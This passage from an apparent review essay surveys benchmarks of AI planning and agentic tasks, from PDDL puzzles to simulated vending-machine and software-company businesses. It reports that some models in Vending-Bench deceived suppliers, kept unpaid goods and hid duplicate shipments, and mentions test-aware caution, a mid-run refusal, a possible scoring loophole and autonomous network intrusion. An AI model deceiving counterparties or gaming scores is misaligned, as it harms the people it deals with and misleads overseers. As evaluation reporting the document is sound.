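Here n is the number of target blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b. It takes two steps to remove each covering block and two to place each target except the bottom one. In one problem with 50 blocks, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 steps.

Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25, and a program that searches only for shortest plans solved none of the problems. However, these programs had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. For these layouts, a short program could also produce the shortest plan every time by uncovering each target block and then stacking the targets. LAMA is designed for any planning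 problem and doesn't have this method built in. The comparison therefore shows that Gemini had learned or worked out a good method for this kind of problem, but it is weaker evidence that Gemini can search for short plans in general.

The paper describes Gemini's precision as nearly perfect, but in the series with many target blocks, about 58% of the plans were valid and only 21% of the problems got a shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues then put two targets in each tower, so that the model could no longer deal with the towers one by one. About as many plans were valid, but the share of problems with a shortest plan fell to 10%, and the valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

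### Long chains of steps

A plan can also fail because it is long, even when every step is obvious. *SokoBench* tests this with a very simple Sokoban puzzle, a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The only solution is to keep moving in one direction and stop at the right moment. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, and the researchers rotated each in four directions to make 80 maps. They ran DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight GPT-oss 120B eight times on each map.

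All three models got steadily worse once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and they almost always failed on the longest corridors. The researchers attribute this mainly to the models losing count. If a model has a small chance p of losing count at each square, its chance of getting through a corridor of ℓ squares is (1 − p)^ℓ. With p at 3%, that is 47% for 25 squares and 5% for 100. GPT-5-mini did better at around 50 squares than this explanation predicts, perhaps because it had memorised something similar.

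Miscounting also explains why GPT-5-mini still made many mistakes when a conventional solver did the planning. It was the only model that the researchers found able to use the solver properly, but it often described a corridor of the wrong length. The map is drawn in typed characters, and a model that misreads it will fail however well it plans. The test is therefore a poor measure of the ability to choose between courses of action, and the *SokoBench* researchers regard the corridors mainly as a sanity check. The PDDL version of Sokoban that Corrêa and colleagues used names every square, so a model doesn't need to count them.

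*HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) tests models on long plans that involve real choices, in a role-playing game with 70 locations and 208 items. The goal is usually to defeat a particular monster, and the model has to work out which equipment would win the fight, which materials that equipment requires, and where to gather and process them. It submits the whole plan at once as a short program and cannot correct it later.

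To choose which equipment to make, the model has to calculate and compare the damage from many combinations. One type of attack does a(1 + b/100) − a(r/100) damage, where a is the weapon's strength, b is the percentage bonus from other equipment and r is the monster's percentage resistance. For example, a fire sword with strength 20 and a 10% bonus does 22 − 6 = 16 points of damage per turn to a monster that resists 30% of fire damage. If the monster also has a 10% weakness to wind (r = −10), a wind sword with strength 17 and no bonus does 18.7 points, so the wind sword is better despite its lower strength.

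The researchers generated 844 tasks and used 180 of them, in nine levels of difficulty, to compare 25 models from 2025 and earlier. Tasks at the easiest level take about 40 actions on average, and those at the ninth take about 660. xAI's Grok-4 completed 91.7% of the tasks, GPT-5 83.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.9%. In a tenth level, the character also had to practise crafts before using them, and the game offered attractive items that were impossible to make. Grok-4 completed 65% of these tasks, GPT-5 20% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5%.

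Anokhin and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 38% of the main tasks, and in well over half of those failures it chose the wrong equipment but carried out the rest of its plan correctly. Weaker models usually chose the wrong equipment and also made mistakes in carrying out the plan. As models improved, carrying out a plan became reliable sooner than deciding what to aim for. This finding is more relevant to strategy than the corridor result, although a program can still calculate the right equipment in *HeroBench* exactly.

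These failure rates are probably out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 of Corrêa and colleagues' problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and developers have released several stronger models since. Few studies have tested those newer models directly on such problems. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) provides the closest evidence, from tests in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 translated written descriptions into PDDL. Their success was close to the maximum on most classical problems, but the translations did not always match the reference versions, especially in an extension of PDDL that includes quantities and durations. Translating a problem correctly does not show that a model can solve it, though a planner that starts from ordinary language must do both.

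### From formal problems to planning in general

Success at these problems is only weak evidence of general planning ability, partly because Corrêa and colleagues gave credit only for valid plans, not for recognizing that a goal was impossible. Valmeekam and colleagues had tested o1-preview's ability to do this, and it correctly identified 27% of impossible Blocksworld goals. With random names, it identified only 16% and also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

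*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten impossible problems among its 50, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck had been removed. Older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, recognised the impossibility in only 32 of 360 attempts. They wrongly claimed that no plan existed in just one of 1,440 attempts at solvable problems.

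The same study compared writing a complete plan with acting step by step. In the step-by-step version, the agent could check the current state at any time, but one impossible action ended the attempt. This should have been no harder, because an agent could read the whole problem, make a full plan and then carry it out. Yet GPT-4o's best result fell from 77.5% of the solvable problems to 40%. Overall, the agents rechecked the state before only 7% of their actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to each action before they had a complete plan. They deliberately chose models without the long intermediate reasoning of newer ones, so current agents may well do better at acting step by step. Corrêa and colleagues report scores only for complete plans, which don't show whether they do.

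The larger limitation is that the problems leave out the four demands of strategic planning. In the delivery example, nothing about the parcel is hidden, no competing courier responds by changing its prices or routes, and the planner never has to weigh speed against the cost of fuel. The fourth demand is handling consequences that build up over time, and it is missing because the planner can work out those consequences from the rules. A bad push in Sokoban can ruin the puzzle many moves later, but the planner can discover this before making a move. A shopkeeper who orders too much stock can't work out the result in advance, because it depends on customers who have not yet decided what to buy.

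## How much do tools, solvers and quick checks contribute?

Agents can usually get help with planning by sending the plan to a checking program, leaving the search for a plan to conventional software, or running a test after each step. Such help raised one model's average on a set of formal problems from 28% to more than 97%, but it didn't improve the results of another model that could already solve them. Agents cope badly when a tool breaks without an error message. They now finish many long technical tasks but still lose money in business, perhaps partly because technical work offers quicker and more reliable checks.

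### Checking a plan or handing over the search

LLM-Modulo, the arrangement that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed, is a loop. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), an early version of their position paper, describes its stages as generating, testing and criticising. In the parcel example, suppose the model puts the driving before the loading and the checker, VAL, rejects the plan. The software sends the model the original problem along with VAL's feedback. The model then puts the loading first, VAL accepts the new plan, and the loop ends.

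Most real tasks need several checkers. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) describes a version for booking trips in which the software gathered the problems that all the checkers found, added them to the prompt and requested a new itinerary. It stopped when the checkers found no problems or after ten rounds. Some checkers worked only on structured plans, so a language model first converted each written itinerary into that form.

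The loop succeeds only if the model eventually proposes a valid plan, so some of the benefit comes from giving the model more attempts. In the Arizona State group's early tests, about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. If ten attempts each had an independent 12% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%, even if the model learned nothing from the objections. The real figure could be lower, because models repeat their mistakes, or higher, because a model can use a good objection to fix its plan. To measure the value of the objections, researchers would have to compare the loop with ten attempts that the model makes without seeing any objections, using the same checker to pick out the valid plans.

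Alternatively, the model can write the problem in PDDL and let a planning program, or solver, find the plan. The solver's plan is certain to work only in the problem as the model described it. If the model omits the rule that a truck is no longer in a city after driving out of it, a truck that drives from Paris to London is formally in both cities. The solver could then have the truck drive first, load the parcel in Paris and unload it in London. VAL would accept this impossible plan too, because it checks the plan against the same faulty description.

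When a model describes a problem for a solver, errors in the description can outweigh the benefit of using the solver. *PDDLCoder* (2026) compares models that plan directly with models that write PDDL for a solver, using 711 problems of 23 types. Models that planned directly solved up to 74.5%, while earlier systems that wrote PDDL solved at most 45.3%. The paper's own system did better than both. It also writes PDDL, but the model can test its description with outside tools and revise it.

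A model can also write a program that solves every problem of a given type. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), models wrote such programs in Python, in a form that guarantees valid plans without an outside checker. Within fixed limits on time and memory, the programs solved more competition problems than conventional planners did. Some models did better when meaningless symbols replaced the names, the opposite of what most of the renaming experiments found. Writing a general method may make a model less dependent on familiar words because it doesn't have to keep track of hundreds of individual steps.

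### When a solver helps

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns an ordinary description of a problem into a plan with no human help. A language model, the orchestrator, converts the description into a structured summary and then into PDDL. A solver looks for a plan, and a validator reports any errors. The orchestrator reads the reports and chooses a specialised agent to make the next repair. For example, one agent corrects PDDL syntax, and another rereads the description for missing constraints. The orchestrator can also write instructions for a new agent suited to the problem. The system is limited to four rounds, and at the end a model translates the plan back into ordinary language.

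The researchers compared this system with the same models answering alone. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs of 50 problems each. The first four tasks come from PlanBench and the last three from Natural Plan, a Google test of everyday scheduling.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with solver | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
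| Depots: move and stack crates | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocksworld, names disguised | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, names disguised | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Find a time for a meeting | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meet friends around a city | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Plan a trip with direct flights | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

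With a solver, GPT-5.4 gained about 70 points on average on the PlanBench tasks, and the smaller GPT-5-mini rose from 76.6% to 91.6%. Gemini 3 Flash gained about a tenth of a point. GPT-5.4 only had to understand each problem and state it exactly for the solver, which it did almost perfectly even when the names were meaningless. Its failures without the solver must therefore have come mostly from working out the steps. Gemini 3 Flash could already work out the steps itself, so the solver added almost nothing, at least on problems of this size.

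However, GPT-5.4's scores without the solver are suspiciously low. GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, solved almost three times as many PlanBench problems without one. The test settings probably lowered GPT-5.4's scores, perhaps by limiting how much it could write before answering. If so, the 70-point gain overstates how much a solver helps GPT-5.4 at its best.

The scheduling results are harder to interpret. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, the grader, score the same answers three times, GPT-5.4's score on one task varied by 12 points, so differences of two or four points mean little. The trip-planning scores seem to depend mainly on how travel days are counted. The official answers count a day of travel as a day in both cities, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure. GPT-5.4 probably did the same, and a solver can't correct that kind of mistake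 because it comes from misunderstanding what the user meant.

Writing PDDL can make a capable model worse at planning. On corridors of 90 to 100 squares from *SokoBench*, the system raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from about 13% to 34% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. Translating the problem into PDDL added a step where Gemini could make mistakes on corridors it could already solve.

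### Missing and broken tools

The solver in these experiments was always available and always worked. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when tools are hard to find or unreliable. Its 327 tasks are set at an imaginary retailer with 1,665 tools. An agent cannot see the full list, so it has to search for tools by describing the information it has, the information it wants, or both. Each task takes at least five tool calls, because one tool's output is another's input. For example, an agent that knows only a customer's name might have to find an order number before it can look up a refund.

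When no tools were blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, with 77.06% of its answers correct, while GPT-5.4 scored 51.90%. The researchers then blocked some of the tools that agents needed by replacing them, always leaving at least one way to reach the answer. For example, they might replace a tool that looks up a refund with one that returns an error message, gives the refund's status as "tuna", or looks up the order instead. GPT-5.4's score fell to about 30% when only one route was left open, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest one. Length itself probably explains some of the second drop, since accuracy was also generally lower on longer tasks when no tools were blocked.

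For all four models compared, tools that returned nonsense, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund, did more damage than tools that returned errors or tools with a misleadingly similar function. The agents sometimes passed the nonsense on to the next tool, so one bad value could spoil several later steps.

In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed attempts, the agent made some progress, then took a step that led nowhere and never made progress again. Before 78% of the useless calls in failed attempts, a search had already turned up a tool that would have helped. The agents tended to pick tools from their latest searches, although the helpful one had often appeared in an earlier search. Forgetting doesn't fully explain this, because a helpful tool came up again after 42.5% of these calls and the agents often still didn't use it. Telling an agent to keep going whenever it was about to stop with a wrong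 answer raised most models' scores by less than five points.

The better models also searched backward more often, looking first for a tool that could produce the answer and then for the information that tool needed. Across the ten models, the correlation between searching backward and accuracy was 0.80. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solved nothing, made more than 16 forward searches for every backward one. The ten models differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't establish that searching backward caused the success, but one would expect an agent that plans toward a goal to search this way.

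Newer models may do better, and these models might too if they could reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues capped each response at 8,192 tokens, an eighth of the limit that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, although Liu and colleagues' agents respond many times in each task.

### How much the harness matters

Zang (2026), in *FromPitch2Board*, varied the model and the harness separately in a simulated football club. The score compares an agent with a simple rule-based manager:

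Z = (agent's average points − rule's average points) / standard deviation of the rule's points

A score of 0.5 means the agent beat the rule by half of the rule's normal variation between seasons. Zang ran two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, in a basic harness with no memory between decisions and in three programming harnesses: Pi, Claude Code and Codex. For an agent with full control of the club, moving from the basic harness to one of the others raised the score by 0.18 to 0.48. Replacing Flash with Pro changed it by −0.08 to +0.09.

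The harness mattered more than the model in this comparison, but the two models came from the same developer and were about equally good at the task. When Zang ran four models in the basic harness, their scores ranged from 0.08 for GPT-5.6 to 0.76 for DeepSeek Pro, a wider gap than any change of harness produced. Some of the harness gains could also be chance, such as the gain of 0.18, which has a standard error of 0.22.

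GPT-5.6 did badly because it skipped many decisions, even though its tools worked. It was the best of the four models as a coach who only picked the team and its tactics, earning 46.1 points a season. Its total rose to 58.1 when it could also buy players, then fell to 46.8 when Zang added sales and budgets. It made no invalid tool calls, but the share of decisions it skipped rose from 1.1% to 57.9%, and it began to neglect match-day choices that it had almost always made before. Zang tested GPT-5.6 only in the basic harness, so a harness that prompts the model to act might prevent this.

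It isn't clear why the programming harnesses helped. Memory does not seem to be the reason, because Flash did slightly worse in Claude Code when it kept its session between decisions, although that difference could be chance. The advantage also disappeared in a separate, longer comparison over three seasons, with Claude Code set to keep no memory. Flash finished the third season with 79.0 points in the basic harness and 73.8 in Claude Code.

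Results elsewhere are just as mixed, and a harness that suits one job may not help with another, or may even make performance worse. Programming harnesses made two models worse at running the simulated company in CEO-Bench. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional tasks, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash passed 29.5% in Codex and the same share in Claude Code.

### Long technical tasks

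METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task an agent can complete. It times people on a large set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Length here means human working time, so an agent with a "one-week" result may have finished in hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

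Models did much worse when the tasks called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The longest tasks that agents have succeeded at are software projects with very exact specifications. A METR researcher recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that by February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured task lengths had suggested. An agent writing a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, can test it on thousands of existing programs and see which ones fail.

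The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported another rapid advance in December 2026. It tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April, according to the institute, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an exercise on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The newer exercise, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The table combines results from the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

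| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in 11 attempts; an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 attempts |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The conditions were favourable, however, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result shows that an agent can complete a long and difficult technical task alone, but not that it could do so against people trying to stop it.

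### Does quick feedback explain the contrast with business?

Checks can greatly improve an agent's chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task has 200 steps, the agent gets each one wrong 2% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Without checks, the agent succeeds about 2% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰). If a test catches every mistake and the agent gets one more try at that step, a step fails only when both tries do, which happens 0.04% of the time. The agent then completes the whole task 92% of the time. But if the test misses half of the mistakes, the success rate falls to about 13%. Most of the benefit is lost when the check is this unreliable, which is consistent with the damage that silent failures did in PlanBench-XL.

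A programmer can usually undo a change that fails a test and try again within minutes. Feedback on a business decision is slower and less certain. Suppose a drinks machine sells 12 cans a day on average, and daily sales vary as they would if customers arrived at random, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The operator wants to know whether a lower price raises sales by 10%. The operator would need about 67 days of sales at each price for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error. By then a rival may have opened across the street, and the operator cannot take back the discounts.

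Quick checks also help developers train models. Newsroom America notes that rewarding successful attempts has driven progress in programming and mathematics but is harder to do when success is vague or slow to confirm. METR (2026) found the same unevenness in Claude Mythos 5.2. It called the model a substantial advance over Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks" but doubted that it could fully automate AI research.

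Results from real office work, which seldom comes with an automatic test, also fit this explanation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths projected from benchmark scores with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the projections are estimates from a general index of ability, not METR's measurements. Real work also differs from benchmarks in ways other than the speed of feedback.

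Results on Agents' Last Exam are harder to explain by feedback. Programs grade all 122 of its tasks, yet in November 2026 the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed only 45.9%. The programs compare the work with reference answers that the agent never sees, so the agent may still get little feedback while it works. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4% with partial credit, which suggests that it often got most of a task right but missed something that a visible test might have caught.

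More frequent information doesn't always help, either. In one of Zang's experiments, agents could watch the score during each football match and change players or tactics at four moments. DeepSeek Pro often made changes and finished the season with 9.6 fewer points on average (standard error 3.75). The agent may have reacted to luck, because a half-time score is quick feedback but a poor guide to whether the tactics were right.

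The model's own ability matters as well. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra faced the same simulated network, and one failed every time and the other never did. Faster feedback during the exercise cannot explain the difference, although better use of feedback in training might. Zero Energy also had no active defenders, so agents may find such tasks easier than business tasks partly because nobody is working against them.

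If feedback matters mainly in training, agents should improve quickly at running simulated companies, where developers can score thousands of attempts automatically, and more slowly at running real ones. If it matters mainly while the agent works, giving the same agent earlier and more reliable sales figures should improve its decisions without further training.

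## Can agents steer a simulated company?

The best agents can turn $500 into about $15,000 by running a simulated vending machine for a year in Vending-Bench 2. Most agents still lose money in CEO-Bench, where they run a simulated software company that must spend heavily before it earns much. The two simulations differ in how soon a good decision makes money, and a model that does well in one can do badly in the other.

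### A year with one vending machine

Vending-Bench 2 replaced the simpler Vending-Bench that Andon Labs published in 2025. Suppliers can now quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent also has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine on a street in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers and negotiates with them by e-mail, and new messages arrive overnight. Its orders are delivered to a storeroom, and the agent moves the goods into the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Card payments reach the bank within a day, but cash stays in the machine until the agent collects it. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for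 more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

Only the money in the bank at the end counts. Unsold stock is worth nothing, so a good agent orders less in the final weeks.

Much of the skill lies in buying cheaply. If a can of soda sells for $3, an agent that buys it for $0.80 makes $2.20. An agent that pays $2.40 makes $0.60, so it has to sell almost four times as many cans to earn the same. In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 a can, and it once paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business. Andon Labs says that today's leading agents get good prices by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers.

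The table shows average final balances from September 2026, including those reported for three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
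| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Epoch AI compares such scores with Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. In November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led, the best models earned about a tenth of that. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of it.

The $63,000 is a calculation, not the result of people playing the game. It starts with the most profitable item that early agents had found, family-size bags of Doritos, and assumes that a good negotiator could buy them at half price. It also assumes that 60 days of sales data would be enough to work out how best to stock the machine, which would then earn $206 a day for the remaining 302 days. A person might do worse, or much better by selling something more valuable than crisps. The estimate shows that agents have plenty of room to improve, but not how they compare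 with a skilled shopkeeper.

Progress has also been less steady than it looks from the record scores. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the earlier Opus 5. Even if the records kept rising by $822 a month, the rate of Andon Labs' trend line, they would take almost five more years to reach $63,000.

Some of the money comes from cheating. Andon Labs found that all three models it added in September deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about the terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The final balance includes these gains, so a high score partly reflects a willingness to do things that could cause a real shop to lose its suppliers or face legal action.

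A model can also do badly because it recognises the test. According to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, although it is among the strongest models on other tests. It remembered a paper describing how the simulation calculates demand, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. Its suspicion may have caused this caution, but a naturally cautious model could have behaved the same way.

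### A software company with hidden customers

In CEO-Bench, a simulation by Chen and colleagues, an agent runs a company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the run ends if its cash falls below zero. In each simulated week, the agent can take any number of actions before moving to the next. It writes Python programs that use its 34 tools to set prices, buy advertisements, fund research and negotiate with large clients, and it can look up payments, subscriptions and support requests in a 19-table database.

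The simulator creates individual customers from 26 groups. Each customer has a private minimum quality they will accept at a given price, and they subscribe if the product seems to meet it. When the next bill is due, they compare again and cancel if no plan meets their minimum.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer on a $25 plan requires a quality of 60 and experiences 64. A competitor then launches a better product, which raises the customer's minimum to 66, and the customer cancels on the next billing day. The agent can't see either quality score. It sees the cancellation, perhaps weeks after the launch, and has to work out whether the cause was the price, a competitor, slow support or an overloaded server.

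The agent's decisions also affect one another. The expected number of new prospects each day in a customer group is a product:

new prospects = reputation × room left in the market × season × economy × reaction to the company's posts × demand surge × (prospects from advertising + referrals)

If a company's reputation halves, the same advertising brings in half as many prospects. An agent that advertises a poor product therefore spends money on customers who soon cancel and whose complaints make its later advertising less effective. The simulator can also give bad experiences a larger effect on reputation than good ones.

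Spending on quality has diminishing returns. The daily gain from work aimed at one customer group is proportional to log(1 + x/5,000), where x is that day's spending in dollars. Doubling daily spending from $6,000 to $12,000 increases the gain by only about 55%. However, competitors find improvements for one group harder to copy than general ones, so an agent that knows its customers can build a more lasting advantage.

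All this makes the bank balance a poor guide to whether a strategy is working in the early months. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 and eventually reached $12.6 million. An agent judging the strategy by that day-30 balance might have abandoned it. In Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, an agent with a reliable supplier can earn steadily by restocking, and daily sales give it some idea of how it is doing.

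### Why the June and July results differ

The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports the original results from June 2026, when three models beat the fixed program used for comparison. No model beat it in the July version.

| Best run | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.6 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | above $1 million |
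| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $33,260 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $11.3 million |
| Fixed program | $15.8 million | $15.8 million |

A change to the rules on usage quotas probably explains much of the fall. A quota limits how much a subscriber can use the product in a billing period, and a low quota lowers the company's computing costs. Chen and colleagues give two different rules for what happens when the quota is too small. In what appears to be the older rule, the simulator subtracts a capped penalty from the quality the customer experiences. In the July text, the simulator scales down all of that quality according to the shortfall.

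Suppose a product has a quality of 60 and the maximum penalty is 10. Under the subtraction rule, a company could cut its quota almost to nothing and still offer a quality of about 50. Some customers would keep paying for software they could hardly use, and serving them would cost the company very little. Under the scaling rule, a quota that met half of a customer's needs might reduce the quality from 60 to 30, and most customers in that position would leave.

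If agents had been profiting from low quotas, the new rule would have lowered their scores. It would not have affected the fixed program's score if that program's quotas already covered its customers' needs, and that score did stay the same. This explanation is based on the formulas, and confirming it would require checking the quotas that agents set in their June runs.

Chance and technical problems also affected the June figures. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its three runs, so its $21.3 million came from a single run. One of Fable 5's runs stopped because the model refused to continue. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in the other two, so the $47.15 million was not entirely Fable 5's work.

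### Is the fixed program a fair opponent?

The fixed program offers three plans, at $12, $25 and $55, and targets only one customer group, S1. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and $200 a day on general improvements. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising, and it stops all this spending whenever cash drops to $100,000. Each week it changes server capacity by at most one level, aiming for 80% use. It never negotiates with large clients, researches the market or offers a discount.

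Chen and colleagues chose these settings by trying all 24 combinations of two price lists, two rules for choosing customers, three levels of spending and two cash limits.

The program had two advantages over the agents. All 24 trials used the same random seed as the agents' runs, so the researchers had in effect fitted the program's settings to that market. The program also reads the simulator's table of which advertising channel works best for each group. Agents have to infer this from past sales, and most do it badly. Choosing randomly among the five channels would put 20% of spending into the best one, and most models in the June analysis put in less.

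However, the program doesn't serve large business clients, which provide about 71% of revenue in the researchers' estimate of the most that anyone could earn. It also cannot change its prices when customers become more demanding or a competitor improves.

The $15.8 million is therefore a poor measure of how well a simple rule would do in an unfamiliar market. To measure that, researchers would have to choose the settings in some simulated markets and test them in others, without the advertising table. The result still shows that an agent could have made a large profit with a simple strategy of choosing one group, improving the product for it and continuing to spend while cash was low. Most models also failed at the more basic task of preserving their starting money, and the program's advantages don't explain that failure.

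The estimated maximum of $2.2 billion is a much less useful yardstick. The researchers calculated it by assuming that the company reaches and keeps every customer group at the highest price each will pay, then multiplying the result by 0.49 to allow for delays, difficult negotiations and cancellations. They present it as a rough estimate of the room left for improvement, and no known strategy comes close to it.

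### What the stronger runs had in common

The best agents in the June version used the database to answer specific questions about the business. On day 77, with $1.27 million in the bank, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a small simulation of its own company. The simulation tracked each week's new subscribers separately and projected future cash under several sets of assumptions. By default, it assumed that 13% of customers would leave at their first renewal. The worst case raised that to 25% and also assumed a smaller market and fewer sign-ups. The projections for week 26 ranged from more than $8 million in debt in the worst case to almost $30 million in cash in the best.

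The agent learned from this range which facts were worth finding out, even though the range was too wide to be useful as a forecast. If a few percentage points of customer loss make the difference between a fortune and bankruptcy, measuring that loss early is more valuable than almost anything else the agent could do.

GPT-5.5 did something similar with its sales records. The simulator never directly reveals what different clients would pay, so the model inferred it by comparing accepted and rejected offers. By day 133, its records showed that it had lost 403 of the 413 prospects in one group of business clients after offering them a plan at about $40.

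The two leading models each directed almost 90% of their development spending at particular customer groups. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, directed only 10%, and the other models averaged 43%. The two leaders also put more of their advertising money into the best channel. Chen and colleagues report that these two models noticed competitors sooner than most, based on a crude measure, the time until the word "competitor" first appeared in the agent's files.

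Successful models tended to have these habits, but the researchers did not test whether the habits caused the success. One test would be to give a weak model the right advertising channels and see whether its profits rise. Taking more turns does not seem to help. GLM-5.1 took more than 51 turns per simulated week and went bankrupt in all three of its June runs, while Opus 4.8 took fewer than 11 and survived all three of its runs.

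The two leaders followed different plans. GPT-5.5 kept its customers throughout its best run. Opus 4.8 built a larger customer base early, then cut its spending and let it fall to zero partway through. Opus 4.8 still ranked higher because it finished with more money, $27.8 million, and CEO-Bench counts only the cash in the bank on day 500. The owner of a real company would not prefer that result to having slightly less money and a working business.

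### Shorter runs and different software

In the 50-day version of the simulation, GPT-5.5 was the only model to make a profit in June, and none did in July. On day 30 of Fable 5's best long run, its balance was still far below where it started, which suggests that 50 days may be too short to earn back early spending.

But the agents knew they had only 50 days. A sensible agent would have avoided investments that take months to pay off, and one that spent almost nothing would have kept most of its $1 million. Finishing slightly below the starting balance could therefore be a reasonable result in the short version, but losing much of it would show that the agent had failed to adjust its plans to the deadline.

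Programming harnesses made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol perform worse in July. Chen and colleagues had found the same effect in June with Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. They suspect the cause was the harnesses' built-in instructions, which are written for software engineers.

Their own harness is simple. At the start of each simulated week, it erases the record of the agent's actions and keeps only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. The researchers first tried two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, but found that neither managed the growing history reliably for 500 days. Yet Pi was one of the harnesses that improved results in Zang's simulated football club.

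### Where the simulations agree and disagree

Some models rank very differently in the two simulations. The table compares their averages in Vending-Bench 2 with their best runs in the July version of CEO-Bench.

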